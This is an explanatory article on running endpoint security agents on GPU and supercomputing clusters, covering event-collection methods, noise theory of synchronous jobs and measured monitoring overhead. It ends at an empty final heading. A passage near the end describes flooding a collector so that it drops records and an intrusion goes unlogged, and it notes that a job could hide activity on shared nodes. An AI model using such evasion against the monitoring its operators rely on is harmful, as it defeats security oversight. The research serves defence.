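# Endpoint Security Agents on GPU and Supercomputing Clusters: Overhead, Exemptions and Blind Spots

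## What an endpoint agent does and how a GPU cluster is built

Endpoint security agents are programs that record what happens on a computer and report or block whatever looks malicious. Large organisations tend to put one on every machine they own. Texas A&M University, for example, installs one on every host that can run it unless the chief information security officer approves an exception. Operators of supercomputers and GPU clusters often leave the agent off the compute nodes, which are the servers that run users' jobs, or disable some or all of its features, because they worry that it will slow jobs, cause crashes and add maintenance. A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a chip that does many calculations in parallel. A GPU cluster is a group of servers, each with several GPUs, that runs scientific simulations and trains large AI models.

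How justified that fear is depends on when the agent runs, which processor it uses, and what the job is doing at the time. There are few public measurements of commercial agents on large GPU clusters, so a good deal of the argument is based on how agents and clusters work.

### One program start, from hook to response

Antivirus software reads a file's contents, either on a schedule or when a program opens the file, and looks for patterns from known malware. Its overhead grows with the number of bytes it reads. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) records events, such as a process starting a program, opening a file or connecting to an address. Its overhead grows with the number of events, regardless of file size. If an intruder uses only the tools already on a machine, a file scanner has no malware to match, but the intruder's actions still produce events that EDR can record. Many products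 do both, which is one reason arguments about "the agent" easily become confused.

Suppose a Python process in somebody's job starts curl, a download tool, on a Linux server. To do this, Python makes a system call named execve, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The agent has an event hook on this call, a piece of code that runs whenever the call happens and writes a short record. Falco is an open-source tool that checks kernel events against security rules, and the *Kernel Events* part of its documentation gives the record format. Each record starts with the time in nanoseconds, the ID of the thread that made the call, the record's length, the type of event and the number of parameters, followed by the parameters.

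The hook writes the record to a buffer in memory that the kernel shares with the collector, the agent's background process. If the collector falls behind and the buffer fills, the record is lost. Falco counts these losses every second, and the operator can set it to ignore them, log them, raise an alert or exit.

A record that thread 48213 started curl is of little use to someone who does not know which program or user the thread belonged to, or whether it ran inside a container. The collector therefore adds this context from its own table of running processes. To keep the table correct, it must trace extra events. In a test configuration that the Falco project describes, with a single rule about program starts, Falco traces 18 system calls, two for the rule and 16 for the table.

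Some analysis happens on the host. Falco compares the stream of events with its rules there, according to Falco's *Event Sources*. A single thread handles the main stream, so slow rules can make events back up in the buffer, where some may be lost. Some agents can also block activity at this stage. Texas A&M University warns its staff that Elastic Defend, its EDR product, may kill a process, though it expects this to be extremely rare.

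*Are we there yet?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2023) studies EDR systems that link each event to the events that led to it. In a common design it describes, the agent on the host collects data, cleans it, may compress it, and sends it to a central server. The server looks for attacks with hand-written rules or machine learning and links related alarms. Human analysts then check the alarms and respond, for example by cutting the host off from the network. Linking matters because a single event, such as Python starting curl, is not by itself a sign of an attack. In a real attack that the paper reconstructs, a hijacked Windows web server launched a compiler to run a trojan, and a remote-control tool and a backdoor followed. The analysts learned how the intruder had got in by tracing the chain of events back to the web server.

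Even an agent that is working properly records only some of the activity on a machine. According to Trend Micro, its Linux agent records events such as process creation under standard settings, but it records file opens only in a "hypersensitive mode" and does not record file deletions unless the customer contacts support. Vendors' default settings already give up some visibility to reduce overhead, before a cluster operator changes anything.

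### Four ways to collect the events

The Linux audit system is the oldest of the common routes. According to Red Hat's *Audit system architecture*, the kernel checks system calls against a set of rules and passes the matching ones to a background service, auditd, which logs them. Plugins can pass the events to other programs for real-time analysis. The Linux manual page *audit_set_backlog_wait_time(3)* explains that when auditd cannot keep up, the kernel waits before trying to send more events, for a time the administrator can set, so that auditd can drain the queue. Because the kernel produces these records while handling a program's own system call, the wait can delay the job.

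A kernel module is code that an administrator loads into the running kernel, where it has full kernel privileges. It can hook nearly anything, and it also works on old systems. The version 0.38 edition of Falco's *Kernel Events* lists support from kernel 2.6 onward for the module on ordinary x86 servers, and from 4.14 onward for the older of Falco's two eBPF probes. But a bug in a module can crash the whole machine. *Kernel Panics Caused by CrowdStrike Falcon Sensor on Rocky Linux* (Simpson, 2025) traces crashes on production servers to memory corruption that began in the module of CrowdStrike's Falcon, a widely used commercial agent. The crashes occurred during container operations, which are routine on many clusters.

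eBPF is a facility for running small programs inside the kernel after a verifier has checked them for safety. The hooks sit in much the same places as a module's hooks and spend their time in the same way, inside the job's own system calls. Falco publishes sample statistics from a 96-processor machine on which the hook took 194 nanoseconds on average when a system call began and 205 when it ended. At that rate a process that makes 10,000 system calls a second loses about 4 milliseconds of each second, or 0.4%, while a process that computes for long stretches without calling the kernel loses next to nothing. This is one example in a manual and no benchmark. It does hold a useful detail: the entry hook ran about 19 times for every event in Falco's kernel-side count, so most of the hook's runs seem to have gone on calls that nobody wanted to record.

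Microsoft's Defender agent for Linux now relies on eBPF for supplementary events, having dropped auditd as a source in version 101.2408.0000. Microsoft cites less log noise, fewer clashes between applications over audit rules and lower overhead on file events, but gives no figures. Crashes are still possible despite eBPF's verifier. Microsoft (2024) fixed a kernel memory leak in the eBPF sensor that had made servers with some older kernels unusable, and it still warns that one Oracle Linux kernel can hang with the sensor switched on.

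The fourth route, fanotify, is the kernel's service for watching file access, and virus scanning is one of its stated purposes. The Linux manual page *fanotify(7)* distinguishes notification events, which only inform the listening program, from permission events, which hold up the program requesting the file until the listener allows or refuses access. Bobrowski, who wrote the kernel change that extended permission events to program execution, states that the listener must respond before any further operation on the file can go ahead. In the example, curl would not start until the scanner had finished with it, which can take far longer than a few hundred nanoseconds.

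Fanotify also has gaps that matter on a cluster. It does not report file access through memory mapping, a common way of reading large files, or anything other machines do to files on a network file system.

| Method | In the job's own system calls | In a background process | In memory | On the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| auditd | Rule check; a pause if the queue is full | Writing the log, feeding plugins | Queue of waiting records | Only if the log goes to a remote server |
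| Kernel module | Hook code | Collector and local rules | Buffers shared with the collector | Upload of events |
| eBPF | Hook code | Collector and local rules | Buffers, often one per processor, reserved in advance | Upload of events |
| fanotify | Little for notifications; the listener's full response time for permissions | Reading and scanning the file | Event queue | Fetching the file again, if storage is remote |

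Texas A&M University tells staff to expect the main process of Elastic, a complete commercial agent, to use 200 to 300 megabytes of memory and around 5% of total processor time. That much memory is trivial on a GPU server, but 5% of a 96-processor machine would be nearly five processors. The 5% figure probably applies more to ordinary office computers than to large servers.

### The four zones of a cluster

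The standard description of a cluster from a security point of view is in *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued as Special Publication 800-223. It divides a cluster into access, management, computing and data storage zones.

Users connect to the cluster through the access zone, the only zone with a direct connection to outside networks. It holds the login nodes, where users type commands and submit jobs, and servers for data transfer and web portals. These machines behave much like ordinary company servers, and Guo and colleagues note that ordinary security tools work on them.

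The management zone is for administrators. Its servers hold the configuration of every other machine, collect the logs, and run the scheduler, a program such as Slurm or Kubernetes that divides the hardware among users. If a user asks for eight nodes for two days, for example, the scheduler finds eight free nodes and starts the user's programs on them. Users don't need to access the management servers directly.

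The computing zone contains the compute nodes, from a handful to tens of thousands. Administrators manage them in groups, using system images stored in the management zone. Each image is a complete copy of an operating system with its software, and many nodes can start from the same one. A security agent included in an image is therefore on every node that starts from it, as is any mistake in the agent's settings. Some nodes have no disk and depend on remote storage. On these nodes, the agent's local data is held in memory and lost at the next restart. Guo and colleagues recommend cleaning nodes between jobs, and list a reboot as one way to do it. They add that remotely mounted storage may disable some security tools altogether.

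Compute nodes usually sit on two networks. An ordinary network carries maintenance traffic and is the natural path for an agent's uploads. A fast network, such as InfiniBand or Slingshot, carries the job's data. It supports remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one machine read or write another's memory without the operating system handling each message, so this traffic may bypass the kernel and the agent's hooks there. The GPUs also do their arithmetic outside the kernel. An agent on the main processors cannot slow that arithmetic directly, but it can delay those processors in sending the GPUs their next piece of work.

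The data storage zone is built around a parallel file system such as Lustre, which spreads files over many servers so that thousands of nodes can read and write at once. Each compute node typically reaches it through a dedicated kernel module, so an agent that also loads a kernel module shares the kernel with at least one other piece of delicate code. Existing antivirus scanners are designed for a single machine, but this storage can easily hold a petabyte or more, and Guo and colleagues warn that scanning can slow running jobs. They suggest scanning files as users write them, with batch scans later. Guo (2024), in *NIST High-Performance Computing Security Working Group*, goes further and lists antivirus scanning among the standard controls that are not applicable or not reasonable on such systems.

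Compute nodes are no less important. Each node that mounts the file system uses its own operating system to enforce which users can read which files. Guo and colleagues point out that, depending on the configuration, administrator rights on one compute node may amount to administrator rights on every system in the cluster. They recommend measuring the performance penalty of each security tool and applying different controls to different kinds of node.

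### Training hosts and inference hosts

An endpoint agent's workload can differ greatly between two GPU servers with identical hardware, depending on the jobs they run. A training host spends days or weeks on one job. Most large training runs are synchronous, meaning that every node computes its share of a step, exchanges results with the others, and waits for all of them to finish before starting the next step, so one late node can delay the rest. Program starts are concentrated at the beginning of the job, when the launcher starts the processes and each one loads its libraries. After that, the host mostly handles GPU computation and RDMA transfers, interrupted by reads of training data and by checkpoints, which are saved copies of the partly trained model. How often the agent's hooks run depends largely on the data, since a job that reads millions of small image files opens files far more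 often than one that streams a few large files.

An inference host uses a trained model to answer requests. Each request is short, and the operator usually promises a limit on response time, often at the 99th percentile as well as on average. The agent's hooks on network connections handle more events than its hooks on program starts. If the agent stalls the host for 50 milliseconds, it delays the requests in progress there but does not affect other hosts, unless the model spans several of them.

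Inference hosts are also more exposed than training hosts. An inference host processes input from outside users, even if only through a front-end server, while a training host sits behind a login node and a scheduler. The NIST zones fit a training cluster better, because an inference host combines the work of the computing zone with the access zone's role of serving outsiders. Its risks and event traffic resemble those of a busy web server, so experience with agents on ordinary servers probably applies more safely to an inference host than to a synchronous training job.

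### Five states of coverage

Whether a node "has an agent" is too coarse a question for either kind of host. Five states are worth telling apart.

A node with a *full agent* runs the software as the vendor intends. The agent records its normal range of events, analyses them, sends them to the central server, and can block an action or kill a process.

An *agent with exclusions* also runs, but it is configured to ignore certain paths, programs or events, usually to reduce the agent activity that a busy application triggers. Exclusions vary in scope. Microsoft's global exclusions, for example, apply to both antivirus and EDR, so an operator who uses one to stop antivirus scans of a dataset directory also stops EDR from recording events there.

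*Detection only* means that the agent records and reports but never intervenes. It can't kill a week-old training job by mistake, and programs don't have to wait for its permission, but recording still adds overhead.

A *degraded agent* is present but collects or blocks less than the operator intends, which can happen without anyone choosing it. A clear example is CrowdStrike's "reduced functionality mode", which Duke OIT's *CrowdStrike "Reduced Functionality Mode" (RFM)* describes for the university's staff. A Linux sensor enters this mode when its kernel mode does not support the host's kernel and the host does not meet the requirements for its user mode. It then processes no events and registers no detections, but it still sends heartbeats to show that it is installed, so an inventory that counts heartbeats will count the node as protected. Keeping systems within their full support period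 does not always prevent this, as Red Hat's *CrowdStrike Agent Operating in a Reduced Functionality Mode* concerns such systems found in this mode.

The loss can also be partial. Where eBPF does not work, Microsoft's agent falls back on Netlink, an older kernel interface that still delivers program-start events but not file-system or socket events. Red Hat's *Falcon Sensor pre-7.23 Fails Network Containment on RHEL9.6 and RHEL10* reports that sensors could no longer isolate a host after a change to the kernel's eBPF verifier. A new kernel in a cluster's shared image could cause such a loss on every compute node on the same day.

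*No agent* means the software is absent or switched off. The node may have an exemption, which is a documented decision that certain nodes need not run the agent, or nobody may have added the agent to the image. Any record of what happened on the node must then come from elsewhere, such as the scheduler's logs, the network or the storage servers.

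## Theory: how a small delay on one node slows a whole job

When a vendor says its agent uses "under 1% CPU", the figure is an average over time. Operators of large clusters distrust it even when it is accurate, because each step of a synchronous job takes as long as the slowest node needs to finish it.

A security agent that takes 1% of the time of the processor running a job could pause the job for 10 milliseconds every second, 100 milliseconds every 10 seconds, or a full second every 100 seconds. On one server, the job takes about 1% longer in all three cases. On 1,000 servers that pause at random moments, a job with one-second steps still takes about 1% longer with the 10-millisecond pauses. It takes about 10% longer with the 100-millisecond pauses, and with the one-second pauses nearly every step takes twice as long.

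When other software on a node briefly takes the processor away from a job, researchers call the interruption operating-system noise. A security agent is one of many sources, along with the kernel's timers and the cluster's management software.

### The expected length of a step

Tsafrir, Etsion and colleagues put the argument into a formula in *System Noise, OS Clock Ticks, and Fine-Grained Parallel Applications* (2005). Suppose an undisturbed step takes T seconds, an interruption adds d seconds, and p is the chance that an interruption hits a given node during a step. A node escapes with probability 1 − p. If interruptions on different nodes are independent, all N nodes escape with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one node is late is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The step takes T if no node is late and T + d if one or more are, since several late nodes lose their time in parallel. The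 expected step time is therefore

T + d(1 − (1 − p)^N)

Take a job with steps of one second and an agent that wakes up on each node every 100 seconds and holds up the job for 10 milliseconds. Then p is about 0.01, and each node on its own loses 0.01% of its time. On 10 nodes the chance of a late node is about 10% per step, so the job loses about 0.1%. On 1,000 nodes some node is late in practically every step, and the job loses about 1%, a hundred times the average loss per node. The same agent gives very different results for other step lengths:

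| Nodes | Loss with 0.1 s steps | Loss with 1 s steps | Loss with 10 s steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 6% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |

At first, the job's loss is roughly the average loss per node multiplied by the number of nodes. Tsafrir and colleagues calculate that this approximation is accurate to within 5% as long as N times p is no more than 0.1. The loss then levels off towards d/T, because a step can't lose more than one delay. For a big job, the length of the longest common interruption therefore matters more than the agent's average processor use.

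If the agent wakes up on all nodes at the same moment, they all lose the same 10 milliseconds every 100 seconds, and the job slows by only about 0.01%, whatever its size. Some real noise does coincide in this way, so Tsafrir and colleagues treat their model as an upper bound on the impact of noise.

The formula also assumes that every delay has the same length. The more general version calculates the slowest node's expected time from the distribution of delays. On a single machine running one-millisecond computations, the same researchers found that about 1% took 1.5 milliseconds or longer. From that alone, they calculate that a job would slow by at least 5% on 10 nodes and at least 32% on 100.

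A third assumption, that the nodes wait for one another only once per step, can make the formula underestimate the slowdown. If all 1,000 nodes in the example synchronised 100 times per second, delays on different nodes would mostly add up instead of overlapping, and the job would lose nearly 10%. Large training runs probably fall between these two cases. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a training system in which some groups of GPUs exchange results after every layer of the model, while the copies of the model combine their results once at the end of the step.

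### The missing performance of ASCI Q

The best-known case of operating-system noise is from ASCI Q, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory with 8,192 processors, four to a node. *The Case of the Missing Supercomputer Performance* (Petrini, Kerbyson and Pakin, 2003) used a model to predict how fast SAGE, a large fluid-dynamics program, should run. The model's predictions were typically within 10% of the actual running time on other machines, but on 4,096 processors of ASCI Q, SAGE took twice as long as predicted.

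The problem appeared only when SAGE used all four processors in each node. On more than 256 nodes, the program ran faster with three processors per node than with four. It also spent over half its time in allreduce, an operation that combines values from all processes and gives each the result. (Data-parallel AI training uses the same operation.) The researchers made allreduce seven times faster, but this barely improved SAGE's performance.

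They then suspected noise, so they gave every processor a calculation that should last exactly 1,000 seconds and measured how long it took. The worst processor lost 2.5%, which seemed far too little to explain a program running at half speed. A pattern appeared only after they cut the calculation into a million one-millisecond pieces and added up the delays for each node. Every 30 seconds, the resource manager on every node started background programs that froze a process for 15 and 18 milliseconds. A kernel heartbeat took a few hundred microseconds every 125 milliseconds. One node in each group of 32 also froze for about 335 milliseconds once a minute.

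The researchers removed about ten background programs from all nodes, halved the frequency of the resource manager's checks, and moved some of the heaviest work onto one node in each group. They also stopped running jobs on two of every 32 nodes. With 512 fewer processors, SAGE then did 75% more work per second on average than before, and 2.2 times as much in its best cycles. The researchers had extrapolated the earlier full-machine figure from runs on half the machine, but the improvement is too large for that to matter much.

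None of the software behind the delays was a security agent, but the resource manager's checks look a lot like an agent's routine work, which is also a small task that runs on every node on its own timer. One of the programs the researchers removed was snmpd, a standard monitoring service.

A job that used all four processors on an ASCI Q node left none free for the system's background work, but when a job used only three, the fourth handled that work. A GPU server may have a hundred or more processor cores for eight GPUs, so the operating system can often run an agent's background process on an idle core. It can't move the agent's hooks to an idle core, because they run inside the job's own system calls.

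### Why the pattern matters more than the total

Petrini and colleagues also tested how the same noise affected programs with different step lengths. When 960 nodes synchronised continuously, the kernel's short, frequent interruptions caused 66% of the performance loss. When the nodes computed for 5 milliseconds between synchronisations, long, rare interruptions caused 52% of the loss and the kernel's interruptions caused only 14%. Interruptions slow a program most when they are on a similar scale to its own steps, which the researchers call resonance.

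An agent causes two kinds of overhead. A hook that adds 200 nanoseconds to each system call slows every node by about the same amount in every step, provided the nodes make similar numbers of calls. This overhead doesn't grow with the size of the job, so 0.4% on one node is still about 0.4% on a thousand. The overhead from file scans, bursts of uploads and reloads of the detection rules does grow, because these may happen at a different moment on each node.

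In *Characterizing Application Sensitivity to OS Interference using Kernel-Level Noise Injection* (2008), Ferreira, Brightwell and Bridges added artificial interruptions to Catamount, a minimal operating-system kernel for supercomputers, and ran applications on up to 10,000 nodes. Interruptions that took 2.5% of processor time had no effect in some runs and slowed the application by a factor of 20 in others, depending only on how often they came and how long they lasted.

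Artificial noise may not resemble real noise, so for *Characterizing the Influence of System Noise on Large-Scale Applications by Simulation*, Hoefler, Schneider and Lumsdaine (2010) recorded noise on four large systems and fed the recordings into a simulator. They simulated individual group operations with up to a million processes and three whole applications with up to 32,000. A network ten times faster did not let the applications scale any further, because noise had become the bottleneck.

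*On System Noise and Large-Scale Applications* (Hoefler, 2011), a talk on the same work, gives the noise level of each system. None lost more than 0.26% of a core's time to noise. The Cray system had the least, at 0.02%, but that noise still slowed simulated jobs severely. An IBM system running ZeptoOS, a version of Linux, had four times as much noise and hardly any slowdown. In one simulation, the ocean model POP ran at less than half speed. These results are simulated, but the simulator's average error was below 2% in tests of two applications on a real cluster.

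The slowdown stays very small until the job reaches a certain size and then grows, so Hoefler warns in the talk that experiments on a system half the size may mislead. A trial of an agent on 16 nodes could show no problem and still be a poor guide to how it behaves on 1,000. Hoefler also reports that large messages absorb some noise. The delay was smaller when processes exchanged a megabyte instead of a single byte, because part of the interruption overlapped with the transfer. AI training exchanges a great deal of data at once, so it should benefit.

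Operators can measure the pattern on their own nodes with a tool included in Linux. It reports the total noise over a period, the longest single interruption, and a count of interruptions from each type of source, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *OSNOISE Tracer*. Running it with and without the agent gives rough values for d and p, which are much more useful than an average.

### How a GPU's queue hides delays

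In the older studies, the processors that suffered the interruptions did the calculations themselves. In a GPU server, the host places operations in a queue, and the GPU works through them. If the host stops for d milliseconds while the queue holds q milliseconds of work, the GPU sits idle only for

max(0, d − q)

With 50 milliseconds of work in the queue, a 10-millisecond interruption causes no delay, and an 80-millisecond interruption causes a 30-millisecond delay. This visible delay replaces d in the step-time formula.

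During the main part of a large training step, q can be large, because each operation on a big model keeps the GPU busy for much longer than the host needs to issue it, so the host gets ahead. The queue can run low when the next batch of training data isn't ready, because the host has nothing to issue. It can also run low when the program reads a result back from the GPU, for example to log the model's error, because the host usually has to wait until the GPU has finished the work queued before the read. A checkpoint can empty the queue too, unless the program saves the model in the background.

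Inference with small batches has little protection from host delays at any time, since the GPU may finish each operation about as fast as the host can issue the next. *Characterizing CPU-Induced Slowdowns in Multi-GPU LLM Inference* (2026) shows that when processes competed for too few CPU cores, the host could start work on only one GPU at a time. GPUs that should have started together started one after another and spent time idle. The paper recommends more cores than the minimum of one per process. A security agent that uses a core on an inference host with few to spare could cause the same problem.

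The queue prevents a smaller share of the loss in larger training jobs. Suppose that in the earlier example the queue is empty for a tenth of each one-second step and holds more than 10 milliseconds of work the rest of the time. The chance of a harmful interruption on a given node falls from 0.01 to 0.001 per step. On 10 nodes, the loss falls from 0.1% to 0.01%. On 1,000 nodes, it falls only from 1% to about 0.6%, because in most steps the agent still interrupts at least one node while its queue is empty.

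### Host delays in real training runs

The most direct evidence that host delays get past the queue comes from Alibaba. In *SysOM-AI*, Zheng, Mao and colleagues (2026) describe a monitoring system that the company runs across more than 80,000 GPUs. They calculate that if one worker (a GPU and the process controlling it) is 0.3 milliseconds late in every step, a 1,000-GPU job with 100-millisecond steps wastes over 70 GPU-hours a day.

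In one reported case, a worker in a group of eight joined every data exchange 0.6 milliseconds late. All eight GPUs showed 100% utilisation, and their calculation times matched to within 1%. The delay came from the host, where the operating system was processing incoming network packets on the same core as the thread that managed the GPU's communication. The packet processing took only 1.74% of the worker's processor time. The server presumably had other cores available, but this work was tied to that one.

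In another case, closer to what an agent might do, a management program periodically made systemd, the Linux service manager, reload its settings. The reload invalidated the kernel's cache of file names, so every process that opened a file, including those loading training data, had to compete for a lock. Steps took 60% longer on the affected nodes. In a third job, an update made a logging program record more detail, and throughput fell by 10%. Every worker slowed down equally, so comparing workers did not reveal the problem.

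Over six months, the system flagged 2,649 problems and classified 269 of them, about 10%, as interference from the operating system. Zheng and colleagues built the system and picked the cases to show its strengths, and none of the cases involves a security agent. The cases still show that ordinary background software can slow a large GPU job while the GPUs appear fully busy. *Guard* (2026), which covers slow nodes in large training runs, similarly reports that correct processor settings raised training speed by up to 15% with the same GPUs at the same utilisation.

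A study of training jobs at ByteDance suggests a smaller effect. Lin and colleagues analysed 3,079 jobs from the first five months of 2024, each with at least 128 GPUs, and simulated how long each would have taken if all workers had needed the same time for the same work. 42.5% of the jobs ran at least 10% slower than in the simulation, and delays wasted 10.4% of all GPU-hours. But most of the causes they identified were in the jobs themselves. In 39.3% of jobs, the main cause was that the last part of the model had more work than the others. Uneven lengths of training text affected 21.4% of jobs.

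Lin and colleagues also looked for bad servers. The slowest 3% of workers accounted for more than half of the slowdown in only 1.7% of the slow jobs, though those jobs took about three times as long as they should have. Larger jobs were not slowed more than smaller ones, which is hard to reconcile with a theory in which noise grows with the number of nodes. The researchers suggest this is because engineers watch and tune the largest jobs more carefully, and because smaller jobs more often train on long texts.

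These results don't rule out noise from agents. Random interruptions move from node to node, so a search for permanently slow workers would miss them. The 1% loss in the worked example is also far below the 10% at which the study counts a job as slow. Garbage collection, in which a program stops to free unused memory, is one of the common causes the study names, and it is a host delay. Still, dividing the work evenly would have sped up a typical ByteDance training job more than removing a well-behaved agent.

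There seems to be no GPU counterpart to the noise experiments on 10,000 nodes. *Host-Side Telemetry for Performance Diagnosis in Cloud and HPC GPU Infrastructure* (2025) deliberately disturbed a GPU workload, for example by running a competing process on the same cores, but only on a single node with four GPUs. Zheng and colleagues measured the overhead of their monitoring on just two GPUs. Until someone runs such a test at scale, the best guide is the length of the delay relative to the length of a step. In one job that *Guard* describes, a step took 8.4 seconds after engineers repaired a slow network path. If the nodes synchronise once per step, a 10-millisecond wake-up can slow such a job by at most about 0.1%. An agent would have to stall a node for nearly a tenth of a second, while the GPU's queue was empty, to slow the job by 1%.

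## Controlled tests: what monitoring costs on one machine

Several research groups have measured the overhead of monitoring on single machines, with results ranging from 0.1% to 821%. Both extremes come from the same study, and the gap between them depends mostly on how often the monitored program calls the kernel and whether the collector has its own processor core.

### Three collectors on eight machines

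For their study of EDR systems that link events, Dong and colleagues interviewed ten managers at organisations that make or use EDR, among them Trend Micro and ByteDance. Eight of the ten ranked the burden on the protected machine as the most important factor in choosing a product. In a follow-up questionnaire with 37 usable answers, the most popular limit was a slowdown of less than 3%. Only one of 20 recent academic systems came with a measurement of its burden on the machine.

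Dong and colleagues therefore tested three open-source collectors: auditd, and the tracing tools Sysdig and LTTng, which record system calls and other kernel events. They ran seven applications on four physical and four virtual machines with 1, 4, 16 or 32 cores. They ran each test ten times and compared the results with the same application on the same machine without a collector. The collectors only wrote their records to a file in memory. A complete EDR system does more with its data, so the researchers expect its overhead to be higher than what they measured.

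The 821% overhead was measured with auditd and the Nginx web server on a one-core virtual machine. With 1,000 connections open, each request took about nine times as long as without auditd. On the same machine, Sysdig added 68% and LTTng 26%. All three collectors run on a single thread, so on a one-core machine the collector and the web server have to share the core. On the 32-core machines the collector could run on another core, and the overhead for Nginx fell to 11–35% with auditd, 7–16% with Sysdig and 1–12% with LTTng. No GPU server has only one core, so the 821% figure is of little relevance to clusters.

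Extra cores also sharply cut auditd's overhead for two other programs, but it remained high. Postmark is a benchmark that creates, changes and deletes many small files. With auditd, it still ran 78% slower on one 32-core machine and 116% slower on the other. Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory, ran 43–50% slower. Dong and colleagues attribute the slowdowns to auditd's heavy processing and to Netlink, the kernel interface that delivers its records. Their figures fit Microsoft's decision to drop auditd from its agent.

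The collectors barely slowed programs that mainly calculate. The two test programs were OpenSSL, which computed digital signatures, and the compression program 7-Zip. On 32 cores, no collector slowed either program by more than 3.7%, and most slowdowns were below 1%.

Memory use grew with the number of cores because Sysdig and LTTng reserve a buffer for each core. Sysdig used 38 MB on one core and 286 MB on 32. If memory use kept growing at the same rate, Sysdig would use about 1 GB on a 128-core GPU server. That is ten times the 100 MB limit that was the most popular choice in the questionnaire, but still a very small part of such a server's memory.

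### Lost records

A collector that falls behind can discard records, which reduces its work and makes its overhead look lower. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation*, measured both the overhead and the lost records. They also built a prototype, NoDrop, that loses no records. It gives each thread its own buffer. When the buffer is full, the kernel pauses the thread and runs a small piece of collector code inside it, so each program uses its own processor time to handle its records.

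Applications ran 6.58% slower on average with NoDrop, a research prototype, than on plain Linux. That average includes one-core machines. Postmark slowed the most, by 19–31% in the four configurations for which the paper gives figures. OpenSSL, 7-Zip and the Python web framework Django produced almost no events, and slowed by less than 2% on average with either NoDrop or Sysdig.

These results are not an independent check on those of Dong and colleagues. The two papers share several authors, the machine sizes and most of the applications, and some of their Sysdig results are identical, such as 5.70% for Redis on one of the 32-core machines. One paper describes that machine as virtual and the other as physical, so neither paper is a safe basis for comparing virtual and physical machines.

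To overload the collectors, Jiang and colleagues wrote a script that starts one process per core, each repeatedly asking the kernel to write data. On 32 cores, Sysdig lost more than 98% of the records and LTTng lost 60–72%. Auditd lost nearly everything as soon as the script reached 1% of its top speed. On one core, Sysdig lost only about a third and LTTng lost none. A 32-core machine can produce far more events than a single-core one, but the collector still handles them with a single thread, which keeps the overhead low on a large machine but makes the losses worse.

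Even with buffers enlarged to 768 MB per core, the largest size that did not crash the machine, Sysdig lost 86–88% of the records on 32 cores.

An attacker can use these losses. In another test, Jiang and colleagues ran two web applications on a 16-core server, flooded one with requests from 20 simulated visitors, waited a few minutes, and then broke into the other. They counted the attack as a success if the collector had no record of the intruder's connection. Sysdig and auditd missed all 120 attempts, LTTng missed 107, and NoDrop missed none. Putting the two applications in separate control groups, which limit how much processor time each may use, barely helped, as Sysdig still missed 115.

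The attacker needs no administrator rights for this, only a way to make some program busy. On a shared compute node, one user's job could therefore hide another user's activity, even by accident. On a single-user node, the user could hide an intrusion behind their own job.

A flood also slows unrelated programs. On one core, Sysdig's overhead on OpenSSL rose from less than 1% to 43–47% while the script was running. On 32 cores, it was only 1–5%, because the collector could run on a different core.

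A monitoring system can lose most of its records and still have high overhead. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-source research systems that record how events on a machine are connected. CamFlow slowed a network test by 55% and a file test by 45%, and still lost about 95% of the records in both. SPADE, which collects its data through auditd, lost 91–99%. Only eAudit lost nothing in any test, with an overhead of 5.9% for network activity and 12% for files. It achieves this partly by writing a plain stream of system calls without connecting them into a graph. An operator who compares agents by overhead alone could easily choose one that loses most of its records.

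### The price of one event

Houssel and colleagues also measured eBPF hooks separately from any finished product. On a 24-core machine, they accepted 50,000 network connections, created 50,000 files and started a tiny program 50,000 times, with hooks that recorded only the event being tested. They compared the processor time with that of an untraced run, whereas the older studies used running time.

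Of the methods that also record whether the kernel allowed an operation, the one with the lowest overhead uses Linux's security hooks, the points where the kernel checks permissions. It added 0.9% overhead to connections, 1.1% to program starts and 7.3% to file creation. Another method that uses the same hooks added 13% to file creation.

Monitoring files has a higher overhead partly because a hook may run many times for each record it keeps. Linux has no single system call for creating a file, so a hook on system calls has to check every file opening to see whether it creates one. In this test the program opened each file twice, so the hook ran 100,000 times to find 50,000 creations. Recording the outcome required another hook at the end of each call, which doubled the number of hook runs to 200,000. Discarding unwanted events early saves storage, but by then the hook has already taken up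 the program's time.

*Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) puts a price on a single check. Its monitor compares each file opening with a security policy, which took 240 nanoseconds with one prohibition in the policy and 295 with 20. The unmonitored operation took 1,318 nanoseconds, so the check made it 18–22% longer. That sounds like a lot, but few programs spend much of their time opening files. The share of one core that a program loses to the hooks is

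events per second × cost per event

At 295 nanoseconds per file open, monitoring uses 0.03% of a core for a program that opens 1,000 files a second and 3% for one that opens 100,000.

The hook accounts for only part of the overhead, because the collector still has to read the record. If the collector runs on another core, the hardware must move the data from one core's cache to the other's. Jiang and colleagues describe this transfer as a notable source of Sysdig's overhead on large machines. A spare core therefore greatly reduces the collector's overhead for the job but doesn't eliminate it.

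### Physics jobs on a computing grid

None of the programs so far is typical of a supercomputer. The best source for a test with real scientific jobs is *Arhuaco* (Gomez Ramirez, Lara and colleagues, 2018). Arhuaco is a prototype for the computing grid that analyses data from CERN's Large Hadron Collider. It runs each job in its own Docker container, records the job's system calls with Sysdig, and uses a neural network to classify them as normal or malicious.

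The test site had five machines, each with 16 cores and 16 GB of memory. The researchers compared plain Linux, containers alone, and containers with monitoring. They ran one job per core of Linpack, a benchmark that solves systems of linear equations. Compared with plain Linux, throughput fell by 0.4% with containers alone and by 0.5% with monitoring added, so monitoring itself accounted for about 0.1 percentage points.

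They then ran up to ten copies of a production job that simulates, reconstructs and analyses particle collisions. Monitoring made these jobs at most 2.5% slower than containers alone. The containers themselves made the jobs up to 8.6% slower than plain Linux, so a site that introduced both for security would see a larger slowdown than from monitoring alone.

These results are encouraging for operators, but the tests had limits. The researchers did not measure the overhead of recording network traffic, which the full system also needs. They ran at most ten of the physics jobs at once, and each machine had 16 cores, so the collector probably had a free core. The Linpack test kept all 16 cores busy, but Linpack makes few system calls.

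### Performance monitors on clusters

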